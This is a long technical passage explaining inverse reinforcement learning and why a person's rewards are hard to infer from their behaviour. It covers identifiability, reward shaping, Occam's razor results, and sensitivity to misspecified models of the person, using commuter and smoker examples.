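An observer can construct a reward that fits any softmax policy perfectly by taking the logarithm of how often a person chooses each action and multiplying it by the noise scale. Under this reward, every state has a value of zero, so the person would have no reason to look ahead.

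For the commuter, this reward is −1.6 minutes for the highway and −6.5 for the side street. The gap of about 5 minutes correctly predicts 73% highway use. But the reward contains nothing about traffic, so it still predicts 73% after the city has permanently ended the jams. The reward is a copy of his behaviour, so it fails in new conditions for the same reason that imitation does.

Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and then disabled two of its legs. An adversarial imitation method, whose learned reward depended on how the robot originally moved, failed completely. Adversarial IRL, which learns a reward and a shaping term separately and keeps only the reward, enabled the robot to find a new way to crawl. This method is guaranteed to find the right reward only when each action's outcome is certain and the reward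 depends on the state alone.

### More unknowns than observations

The observer usually has to guess the discount factor and the person's world model as well as the reward. The table below counts the free parameters for $S$ states and $A$ actions. The last column gives the counts for Harold Zurcher's bus engines, with 90 mileage bins and two actions.

| | Free numbers | Zurcher's buses |
|---|---|---|
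| Discount factor | $1$ | 1 |
| Reward function | $SA$ | 180 |
| World model | $SA(S-1)$ | 16,020 |
| All unknowns | $1 + S^2A$ | 16,201 |
| Observed policy | $S(A-1)$ | 90 |

In a similar count, Rawat and Rust fix the discount factor and assume rational expectations, which leaves 180 unknown rewards and only 90 observed probabilities to determine them. The shortfall of 90 is the one number per state that reward shaping can vary without changing behaviour.

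In the table, the observer already knows the planner. If the planner is unknown too, there is no obvious limit to what the observer would have to learn.

### Why unlimited data does not help

Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that inferring what people want would be difficult even with unlimited data and computing power. An observer with both could predict everything a person would do. But to help the person do better, the observer would still have to work out which actions were mistakes, as when someone who wants to quit smoking keeps smoking.

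In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved formal versions of this worry. They assume an observer who knows the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, and who must split that policy into a reward $r$ and a planner $G$, where $G(r) = \pi$. The planner here covers everything between the reward and the behaviour, including any false beliefs.

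One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on her cards, that she is winning. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and believe, based on his confidence, that she is losing. Calling is sensible under both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

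The basic theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, since the planner may ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, meaning that an observer can't learn anything about the reward without first assuming something about the planner.

They also ask how much regret a machine could face, compared with following the best policy, if it acted without knowing the reward. A result by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, for any policy the machine might follow,

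$$\max_{r}\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, r) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,r}\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi', r)$$

To see why, let $r$ be the reward with the largest gap, $M$, between the best and worst policies. If the machine's policy falls short of the best by $x$, it beats the worst by $M - x$. Under the opposite reward, $-r$, the worst policy becomes the best, so the machine's policy falls short by $M - x$. The two shortfalls add up to $M$, so at least one must be at least $M/2$.

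An assistant choosing the commuter's road knows only that one of the two is 20 minutes better for him. If it always picks the same road, he could lose 20 minutes every morning. Tossing a coin cuts the expected loss to 10 minutes, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller one. Behaviour can't rule out this worst case, but it is a worst case over every conceivable reward, so machines wouldn't necessarily do this badly with real people.

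### Why simple explanations are no better

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest. The table applies these pairs to the smoker who wishes to quit.

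| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He always wants to do exactly what he does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He always does what he least wants |

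These pairs are simple because a short program can build them from any other pair that fits. It runs the planner on the reward to get the policy, then adds a few lines to turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs. If those steps take at most $c$ extra symbols and $K$ stands for complexity, then

$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(G, r) + c$$

for every compatible pair $(G, r)$, including the simplest one.

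An observer could also reverse the reward. Let $-G$ be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-G)(r) = G(-r)$. Then $(-G)(-r) = G(r) = \pi$, and the reversed pair fits the behaviour just as well. If a sensible account is that the smoker values his health but gives too much weight to the present, the reversed account is that he wants to ruin his health but plans as if he wanted the opposite, with the same bias towards the present. The two accounts differ by a couple of minus signs, so they are almost equally complex, but a machine that accepted the reversed one would try to make him ill.

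These proofs apply to programming languages in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that ordinary languages meet this condition, since picking the largest number from a list takes only a simple loop. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Someone who already knew the correct pair could design a language in which it is written "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program. Occam's razor would then select the correct pair, but only because the designer had built that answer into the language.

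Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes, though they accept that this isn't a proof.

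The conjecture seems likely, but the case against relying on simplicity holds without it, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one regardless. A small difference in length could still matter. If each extra binary digit halves a pair's prior probability, ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the theorems give no reason to expect such a difference to favour the correct pair.

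Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the absurd pairs stay simple even when the measure includes running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them. For example, the smoker might want nothing on weekdays, and at weekends want to do exactly what he does.

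### Fixing one reward in each state

Economists usually deal with shaping by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. This supplies the one number per state that the observer is missing. In Peter Lee and colleagues' study of serial fiction, readers could stop at any time, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that knowing an average reward in each state is also enough. The average might come from separate data where researchers could observe rewards directly.

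Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", as the example of the driver with the nearly empty tank shows. An observer may know that the penalty for stopping is 5 minutes, but a driver who has already broken down has no choices to observe, so the observer must assume a penalty for the breakdown. If the observer assumes 40 minutes, the driver's choices imply no penalty for driving past, but if the observer assumes 0, they imply a penalty of 9 minutes. Both models fit the choices perfectly and make opposite predictions about the reserve tank.

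An anchor also does nothing about an unknown planner. The smoker who wants nothing satisfies every anchor that sets a reward to zero.

### Watching people in more than one environment

The reserve tank would separate the two drivers if the observer could watch them use it. In general, each environment gives the observer an expression for the reward, and the two expressions must agree. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the dynamics of the two environments, then for every state and action

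$$\sigma\log\pi_1(a|s) + V_1(s) - \beta\sum_{s'}p_1(s'|s,a)V_1(s') = \sigma\log\pi_2(a|s) + V_2(s) - \beta\sum_{s'}p_2(s'|s,a)V_2(s')$$

The observer knows everything here except the values $V_1$ and $V_2$, so there are $SA$ linear equations in $2S$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an additive constant, which never affects behaviour.

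Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that a computer can run to check whether environments differ enough to identify the reward. With $S$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank $2S - 1$, meaning that this many of the equations are independent. In 100 sets of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the cases that fail as those in which shaping the reward differently in each environment can give the same result.

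Behaviour in real environments often fails to identify what people want, because those environments contain things nobody can influence, such as the weather. A commuter may hate rainy mornings whichever road he takes. Since he can't change the weather, his dislike never affects his choice, and no number of environments will reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves independently of the person's actions and of the rest of the state. In their model of a firm that faces random changes in productivity, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. They could still recover the reward by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known features, including sales and investment.

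A trustworthy sign showing that the highway is clear puts the commuter in a second environment. His original choices fit the equation $b = 30p - 5$, where $p$ is his believed chance of a jam and $b$ is his liking for the highway, measured in minutes. If he expects a jam one morning in five, $b$ is 1, and if he expects one every other morning, $b$ is 10. Once he knows the road is clear, the highway is better by $10 + b$ minutes. With a noise scale of 5 minutes, he will take it 90% of the time if $b = 1$ and 98% if $b = 10$. The observer can work out $b$ from how often he takes the highway when the sign shows it is clear.

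This works only if he believes the sign. A commuter with $b = 10$ who half trusts it and lowers his estimate of a jam from 50% to 30% will also take the highway 90% of the time. The observer would wrongly conclude that he barely likes the highway.

The observer must also be right about how the commuter plans. If the commuter's noise scale is really 10 minutes, he might like the highway by 5 minutes and expect a jam one morning in six. He will then take the highway 82% of the time when the sign is lit, and an observer who assumes a noise scale of 5 will conclude that he dislikes it by 2.5 minutes. If he instead drives from habit and ignores the sign, he will still take the highway 73% of the time, and the same observer will conclude that he dislikes it by 5 minutes.

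More tests could reveal the noise scale. For example, the observer could close a lane on the side street and see how the person responds to a known delay. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including after every possible test, so more tests would tell it nothing new. New environments help an observer who has the right kind of planner model estimate its missing numbers, but they can't show that the model is the right kind.

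### People with different horizons

Two people who share a reward can also reveal it if one looks further ahead than the other in the same environment. A driver with a discount factor of 0 will usually drive past the station if she doesn't mind passing it and usually stop if she hates passing it. Her choices therefore distinguish these two possibilities, which the more patient driver's choices could not. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this case too, and confirm in a simulated grid of 100 squares that changing only the discount factor is enough to recover the reward.

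The method needs two people who want the same things, and this is easier to arrange in a simulation than in real life. Earlier proofs also assumed that the observer knew both people's discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the observer has these wrong, the true reward may not be among the rewards that fit their behaviour. It offers algorithms that estimate the discount factors and the reward together. These algorithms still assume that each person plans well for their own horizon.

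### Asking people about their mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's judgements of themselves are too unstable to use directly, so a smoker's statement that he regrets smoking may not show what he wants. People's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox in 1974, the respondents disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. People are also unaware of some of their own biases.

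This is a good reason not to treat a person's first answer as final, but people's answers can still be useful evidence. A smoker who says every year that he wants to quit, pays for nicotine patches and asks his friends to hide his cigarettes has given consistent evidence of what he wants, whereas someone's views on an unfamiliar lottery may be weak evidence about anything.

The deeper difficulty is that speaking is also behaviour, so the observer also needs a planner for speech. A man who wanted to ruin his health and always said the opposite of what he meant would make the same statements as the smoker. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people usually mean what they say about themselves. That assumption is very reasonable, but we can't establish it from the smoker's words.

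### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. These assumptions concern what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. The researchers compare their result to David Hume's argument that you can't derive what ought to be from what is. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions.

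A few modest assumptions remove the absurd pairs:

- If what people want affects what they do, the smoker can't be someone who wants nothing.
- If people sometimes make mistakes, he can't always want exactly what he does.
- If people get what they want more often than chance would allow, he can't always be doing what he least wants, and the reversed pair goes too.

Almost no one would deny these assumptions, but they are too weak to settle finer questions, such as whether the woman who never uses her gym membership wants to get fit or just likes having the membership. Stronger assumptions, such as Shah and colleagues' assumption that people plan close to optimally, can settle more of these questions but are also more likely to be wrong.

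Looking inside the person might reduce the number of assumptions needed. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimated her chance of winning from her cards or from Bob's behaviour, and so tell whether she wanted the money. But the observer would have to know that the part of the program labelled "cards" referred to cards. Brains have no such labels, so a neuroscientist would need further assumptions about what each signal means.

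### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to separate what people want from what they believe and how they plan. Five accounts of the commuter fit the fact that he takes the highway 73% of the time. The table shows what each predicts he would do if the side street became 5 minutes slower, or if the city ended the jams and he knew it.

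| How he plans | Noise scale | Liking for the highway | Side street slower | Jams end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By average time, expecting jams on 1/2 of mornings | 5 min | 10 min | 88% | 98% |
| By average time, expecting jams on 1/6 of mornings | 5 min | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| By average time, expecting jams on 1/6 of mornings | 10 min | 5 min | 82% | 82% |
| By best case | 5 min | −5 min | 88% | 73% |
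| By worst case | 5 min | 25 min | 88% | 99.9% |

An observer who knows the noise scale can predict how the driver will respond to a slower side street without knowing what he likes, what he expects or how he treats risk, because a known 5-minute delay shifts the gap between the roads by 5 minutes in every account. The accounts differ on how the jams affect his choice, so they give different predictions of what he would do if the jams ended.

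Behaviour doesn't determine the reward, but it can still determine some counterfactual predictions. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, the economists Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) give necessary and sufficient conditions for this, which a researcher can check before trusting a prediction. In their examples, about firms entering and leaving a market and farmers deciding how to use land, only some predictions meet the conditions.

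Van der Laan and colleagues identify a useful group of questions that behaviour can answer, which are comparisons between two policies in the same environment. Shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so it cancels out in these comparisons. For example, never stopping for fuel is about 22.7 minutes worse for either driver than stopping now, whichever reward is correct. Even using the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward gives the right answer here, although it is useless in a new environment. The comparison must use the person's own discount factor and the original dynamics, because shaping no longer cancels if either one changes.

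The same result applies when an option disappears. Another commuter takes the highway on 60% of mornings, the side street on 20% and a bus on 20%. If the bus stops running, softmax choice predicts that he will take the highway on 75% of mornings and the side street on 25%. The observer doesn't need to know why he liked any of them. But the prediction depends on softmax choice. If he took the bus only when he wanted to avoid the highway, most of those trips will move to the side street.

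Rolland and colleagues extend this to new dynamics by proving that a reward inferred from two environments will correctly predict behaviour in a third if watching someone there would add no information about the reward. In a simulated grid with wind, they could never identify the reward, because the agents can't control the wind. But after observing agents under four wind patterns, they could infer a reward that led to the best policy under a new pattern. They also predicted the simulated firm's investment when its productivity became much more variable, again without identifying its reward.

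Data that don't determine a prediction may still limit it to a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, show how to calculate the narrowest range that the data and the stated assumptions allow. If the observer assumes that the commuter plans by average time with a noise scale of 5 minutes, and that he expects jams on between 1/6 and 1/2 of mornings, then ending the jams will raise his highway use to between 88% and 98%. With no limit on how often he expects jams, the range is 73% to 99.9%.

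## How wrong the inferred reward gets when the model of the person is slightly wrong

The prediction that the commuter will use the highway on 88% to 98% of mornings once the jams end assumes that he plans by average time with a noise scale of 5 minutes. No observer gets such assumptions exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real people's behaviour differs detectably from behaviour simulated with the standard models. If small mistakes about how people decide lead to small mistakes about what they want, observers can improve their models gradually and expect better answers. Otherwise, even a very good model may lead them to infer a badly wrong reward.

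### Measuring the error

Skalse and Abate treat a model of a person as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Let $f$ be the observer's model and $g$ the person's real way of deciding, each with its own planner, world model and discount factor. A person with reward $r$ follows the policy $g(r)$. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward $\hat r$ that explains this policy under the observer's own model:

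$$f(\hat r) = g(r)$$

In the 2023 paper, the observer succeeds if $\hat r$ ranks all policies in the same order as $r$ or, more weakly, if both rewards have the same best policies. Both tests are pass or fail, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead uses a distance between the two rewards.

The obvious distance, the size of the difference between two reward functions, doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes all the numbers but leaves the ranking of policies alone. Rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 are numerically almost equal and rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure called STARC, which first strips out whatever has no effect on the ranking. Reward shaping has no effect, and neither does moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action in a way that keeps the average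 the same. Let $m(r)$ be the smallest reward function that differs from $r$ only in these ways. The distance is then

$$d(r_1,r_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\left\| \frac{m(r_1)}{\|m(r_1)\|} - \frac{m(r_2)}{\|m(r_2)\|} \right\|$$

Dividing by the length removes differences in scale. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward that doesn't.

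The distance also limits how much harm a machine can do by relying on the inferred reward. Suppose the machine switches a person from one policy to another that scores at least as high under $\hat r$. The person's loss, as a share of the gap between their best and worst policies, is at most a constant times $d(r,\hat r)$. When the distance is large, some switch of this kind does serious harm.

### Mistakes that do little damage

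An observer who assumes softmax choice can get the noise scale wrong by any factor and still rank policies correctly. If the observer assumes 5 minutes and the truth is 10, every inferred reward is half its true size. This doesn't change the ranking, so the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is zero.

The 2023 paper also proves that a softmax observer correctly identifies the best policies whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Someone who picks the best road on nine mornings in ten and a random one on the tenth meets this condition. So does someone whose choices get noisier when they are tired. An observer who assumes perfect choice has no guarantee if that assumption is even slightly wrong, which is a good reason to prefer softmax. But the smoker who wants to quit and the driver who brakes too late on ice both fail the condition,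 because the action they take most often is not the best one.

These guarantees hold only in the environment where the observer watched the person. Suppose the commuter's noise scale is really 10 minutes, he expects a jam on one morning in six, and he likes the highway enough to accept 5 extra minutes of travel. An observer who assumes a noise scale of 5 minutes infers that he has no particular liking for the highway, but correctly ranks the highway above the side street. If the side street later becomes 7 minutes faster than it was, the highway is still 3 minutes better for him, but the observer recommends the side street.

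The 2024 paper gives an exact condition for softmax observers. The inferred reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one if and only if

$$g(r) = f(t(r)) \quad\text{for some } t \text{ with } d(r,t(r)) \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } r$$

The person must behave exactly as the observer's model predicts for someone who wants slightly different things. Many ordinary mistakes do not meet this condition.

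### Odds of 51 to 49

Suppose an attendant at the end of the highway sends each car to the north or the south car park. The commuter believes that the odds are 50–50. Arriving at the north car park is worth 1,000 minutes to him, and arriving at the south one is worth −1,000. On average these cancel, so he chooses his road exactly as if he didn't care where he parked. If the real odds are 51–49, however, they no longer cancel:

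$$0.51 \times 1000 - 0.49 \times 1000 = 20$$

A second commuter has the opposite tastes and the same mistaken belief. Both commuters think the highway is 5 minutes better overall, and both take it on 73% of mornings. In reality, it is 25 minutes better for the first commuter and 15 minutes worse for the second. An observer who assumes they both know the real odds will conclude that the highway is 5 minutes better for both. The inferred reward is then a distance of 0 from the first commuter's true reward and 1 from the second's.

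The problem remains even when the mistake is smaller. If the real odds are 50.1–49.9, rewards of plus and minus 10,000 minutes produce the same 20-minute gap. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's dynamics differ at all from the person's, an error below 0.5 can't be guaranteed. The theorem covers any model in which people ignore swaps of reward that leave the average unchanged, which includes nearly every sensible model. The bound is 0.5 because two people with nearly opposite rankings can behave identically, and no single answer can be much closer than 0.5 to both. Skalse and Abate describe rewards this far apart as nearly unrelated. Their formula puts unrelated rewards about 0.71 apart, so 0.5 is a little better than that, but still a very large error.

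A large mistake about the dynamics can make the inferred reward badly wrong even when the rewards are small. In a version of their example, two people walk on a slippery grid where anyone who tries to step right is equally likely to land directly right, up and right, or down and right. The first person gets 3 for landing directly right and nothing for the diagonals. The second gets −3 for landing directly right and 3 for each diagonal. Trying to step right is worth 1 on average to both. On dry ground, where they always land directly right, it is worth 3 to the first person and −3 to the second.

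### A slightly wrong discount factor

Imagine an action that brings a reward of 950 now and −1,000 one step later, whatever the person does in between. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the total is $950 - 0.95 \times 1000 = 0$, so these rewards don't affect their choices and can't be inferred from them. With a discount factor of 0.96, the total is −10. Multiplying both rewards by a hundred leaves the first total at 0 but makes the second −1,000, which could outweigh everything else the person wants.

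Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that if the observer's assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, and actions have any influence on what happens next, the observer again can't guarantee an error below 0.5. In 2023, they had presumed that nearly equal discount factors would lead to similar rankings, and left the question for later work. The result is a problem because researchers often choose the discount factor by convention, as Rust did when he fixed Zurcher's at 0.9999 a month, and because estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

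Skalse and Abate proved that even when an observer correctly models a person as a hyperbolic discounter, the inferred reward is usually too ambiguous to show what the person would do without the bias. They leave open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong kind of discounting. The example of the woman who never uses her gym membership suggests that this can make the inference worse. An observer who knows that she discounts hyperbolically can't tell whether she wants to get fit or just likes having a membership. An observer who assumes that she discounts exponentially has to conclude that she just likes having it, because an exponential discounter who expected to go home instead of exercising would not pay for a membership unless she liked having one.

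### Nearly identical behaviour

A third theorem concerns small changes in the policy, whatever their cause. Suppose the highway is 0.1 minutes better for one commuter and 0.1 minutes worse for another. With a noise scale of 5 minutes, the first takes it on 50.5% of mornings and the second on 49.5%. Their policies are almost the same, but the distance between their rewards is 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in every continuous model, meaning one in which a small change in reward causes only a small change in policy. For any $\delta > 0$, however small, and any $\varepsilon < 1$, there are rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ with

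$$\|f(r_1) - f(r_2)\| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad d(r_1, r_2) > \varepsilon$$

Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because adding 1,000 to the reward for each road makes the rewards large without changing the difference of 0.1 minutes.

This theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because its distance measures harm as a share of the gap between a person's best and worst policies, and for these commuters that gap is a tenth of a minute. Sending them down the wrong road every day would do them almost no harm. The same is not true of the theorems about dynamics and discounting, where the hidden rewards can be arbitrarily large.

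### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. In their set-up, a few parameters $\theta$ determine the reward, and the observer picks the values that make the recorded actions most probable. They measure the error in the model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the policy the model predicts.

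They first show that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the observer's model can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter sets whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person follows the observer's model unless they have an extreme preference for low numbers, in which case they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval. The interval can be so narrow that they still almost never pick a number in it, so the model is nearly perfect. But if the only number the observer sees is in that interval, it is strong evidence of the extreme preference, and the observer misses it.

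The construction places the quirk exactly where the data are, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in $\theta$. Roughly, this means that the probability of each action has a single peak as $\theta$ varies and falls away from it at a minimum rate, $c$. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to prefer vanilla. They then prove that

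$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_g(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\pi_f(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_g$ is the person's policy and $\pi_f$ is the policy that the model predicts for the true reward. The average on the right is over the states that the person actually visits. A better model therefore gives a better guarantee, although the error on the left is squared, so halving the possible error takes a divergence four times smaller.

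They also show that the divergence caused by a wrong world model is at most $2|A|R_{\max}\Delta/(1-\beta)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\Delta$ is the largest total difference in the probabilities of an action's outcomes and $\beta$ is the discount factor. The bound is weak in practice. For odds of 51–49 instead of 50–50, $\Delta$ is 0.02. With two actions, rewards no larger than the noise scale and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 8. By comparison, if someone takes the same road every day and the model gives each of two roads a 50% chance, the divergence is only 0.69.

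The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three small grids, a simulated walker chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a farther one whose size the observer had to infer. Some walkers underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed the walkers had neither bias, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning.

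They then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and moved the observer's model towards it in steps, from near-optimal play to an exact match. The error fell as the model improved. This is a favourable test, because each step mixes in more of the correct model. A researcher who adds one bias to a model and leaves out three others can't be sure that the change moves it directly towards the correct one.

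Log-concavity is also hard to check. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails, and warn that anyone relying on the bound there could make a catastrophic error without knowing it. Their proof also assumes that only one reward fits the behaviour best, which excludes the car park commuters and the hidden 950. That exclusion largely explains why their conclusions differ so much from Skalse and Abate's.

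### Biases that help, and biases misread as noise

A perfectly rational commuter takes the highway every morning whether it is 1 minute better or 20 minutes better, so his choices reveal very little about how much he prefers it. A commuter with a noise scale of 5 minutes takes it on 55% of mornings if it is 1 minute better and 98% if it is 20 minutes better, so an observer can infer how much better it is from how often he mistakenly takes another route.

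In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan looked for this effect across a range of biases. They created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, such as the transition probabilities or the discount factor. They simulated people with each bias in 20 random environments and measured how much probability an observer who knew the bias would give to the true reward, out of 64 candidates. For every kind of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses, there was some strength at which 30 recorded steps revealed more about the reward than 30 steps of perfect planning did.

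In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps and 25% for seven, which is no better than guessing among the four candidate rewards.

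The benefit disappears if the observer mistakes the bias for softmax noise. In a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further off, a walker who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the small reward because the other is out of range. An observer who assumes softmax noise concludes that the walker values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. In the random environments, errors like this often left the observer worse off than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior. The measure exaggerates the damage somewhat because it penalises confident mistakes very heavily, but such mistakes are a real concern in a machine that infers what someone wants.

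An observer often needed to know only roughly which bias a person had. One who assumed the right bias at the wrong strength usually did much better than one who assumed softmax. So did an observer who mistook a fixed horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse. These results are consistent with the theorem that even a tiny error in the discount factor can be disastrous, because the study used only 64 candidate reward functions, each made up of simple rewards for leaving three particular states. None of them could include a hidden reward of 950 followed by −1,000. All of these people were simulated, so the study doesn't show how closely a known bias would describe a real person.

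Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a woman takes the bus to work every day because her car is being repaired. An observer who thinks she could have driven will infer a strong dislike of driving, and the inferred dislike gets stronger with every day of data. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study errors of this kind and find that some are catastrophic (*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, 2021).

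### Do people have rewards like these?

A small mistake about the odds has a small effect if the rewards are limited in size. Nobody would give up 1,000 minutes to avoid a car park. If the observer can safely assume that each parking place is worth between −10 and 10 minutes to the commuter, mistaking 50–50 for 51–49 changes the value of the highway by at most 0.2 minutes.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their results describe the worst case, where a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. They also say that their distance measure is strict and that a weaker one might allow weaker guarantees. An observer who knows which rewards are likely can do better. If a model gives small errors for every reward in some set, and the observer always picks an answer from that set, then a 95% chance that the set contains the true reward means at least a 95% chance that the error is small.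 It is hard to find a set that is small enough to help and still contains what the person wants.

Some realistic preferences are also very strong. Suppose a woman is just willing to spend three extra hours on a train to avoid a flight, because she believes that one flight in 100,000 crashes. Dying in a crash is then as bad to her as losing 18 million minutes, or about 34 years. If the real risk is one in 10 million, an observer who assumes that she knows this will infer a loss of about 3,400 years, even though her belief is wrong by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. So although the worst-case theorems are a poor guide to errors about commuting, they are more relevant to decisions that involve small chances of disaster.

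A simple way to reduce the ambiguity is to forbid rewards that depend on the next state, as most of the models in economics do. For Zurcher's buses, with 90 mileage bins and two actions, a reward that may depend on the next state consists of 16,200 numbers. His policy determines only 90 combinations of them, which leaves 16,110 numbers undetermined. A reward that depends only on the state and the action consists of 180 numbers, so the same policy leaves 90 undetermined.

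Reward shaping accounts for those 90, and it is enough to bring back the car park problem. The commuter's reward can no longer depend on where the drive ends, but he can get 1,000 minutes for whatever he does next in the north car park and −1,000 for whatever he does next in the south one. His actions in each car park don't reveal these rewards, because every action there gets the same amount. The rewards still cancel at 50–50 when he chooses his road. At 51–49 they are again worth 20 minutes, discounted by one step. The discount factor example doesn't change, because it never involved the next state.

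Stronger restrictions can reduce the harm from a wrong model of the person. Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because it no longer affects which policies are best. Hong and colleagues' experiments are similarly restrictive, with only one unknown number in each task. Their results are therefore encouraging for inferring where someone is trying to land a spacecraft, but much less informative about inferring what a person cares about in general.

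### Methods that allow for wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate conclude that researchers need IRL methods that tolerate misspecification. They cite an algorithm by Luca Viano and colleagues (2021) that aims to reduce the effect of errors in the assumed dynamics. They also suggest combining behaviour with other kinds of data, inspecting an inferred reward before using it, and having machines plan on the assumption that the reward may be wrong. These precautions can reduce the harm, but no algorithm can recover the commuter's 1,000 minutes from his choice of road, because he would choose the same road with or without them.

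Another approach is to infer the person's own world model and use it in place of the observer's. This worked for Reddy and colleagues' simulated user with scrambled directions. It would not be enough for the car park commuters, because an observer who knew that both believed the odds were 50–50 would still see the same behaviour from each. The observer could instead tell them the real odds. If they believed the observer, the first would take the highway on 99% of mornings and the second on 5%.

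## How much data an accurate world model takes

An observer needs a world model to infer a reward, because the observer has to work out where each action would have led. A driver who stops for fuel, for example, is avoiding a breakdown that never appears in the record. The observer also needs a world model to predict what the same driver would do with a reserve tank, which means solving the Bellman equation again with new dynamics. The car park example showed that an error of one percentage point in the dynamics can make an inferred reward badly wrong, so it matters how much data an observer needs to get the dynamics nearly right.

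### How one-step errors add up

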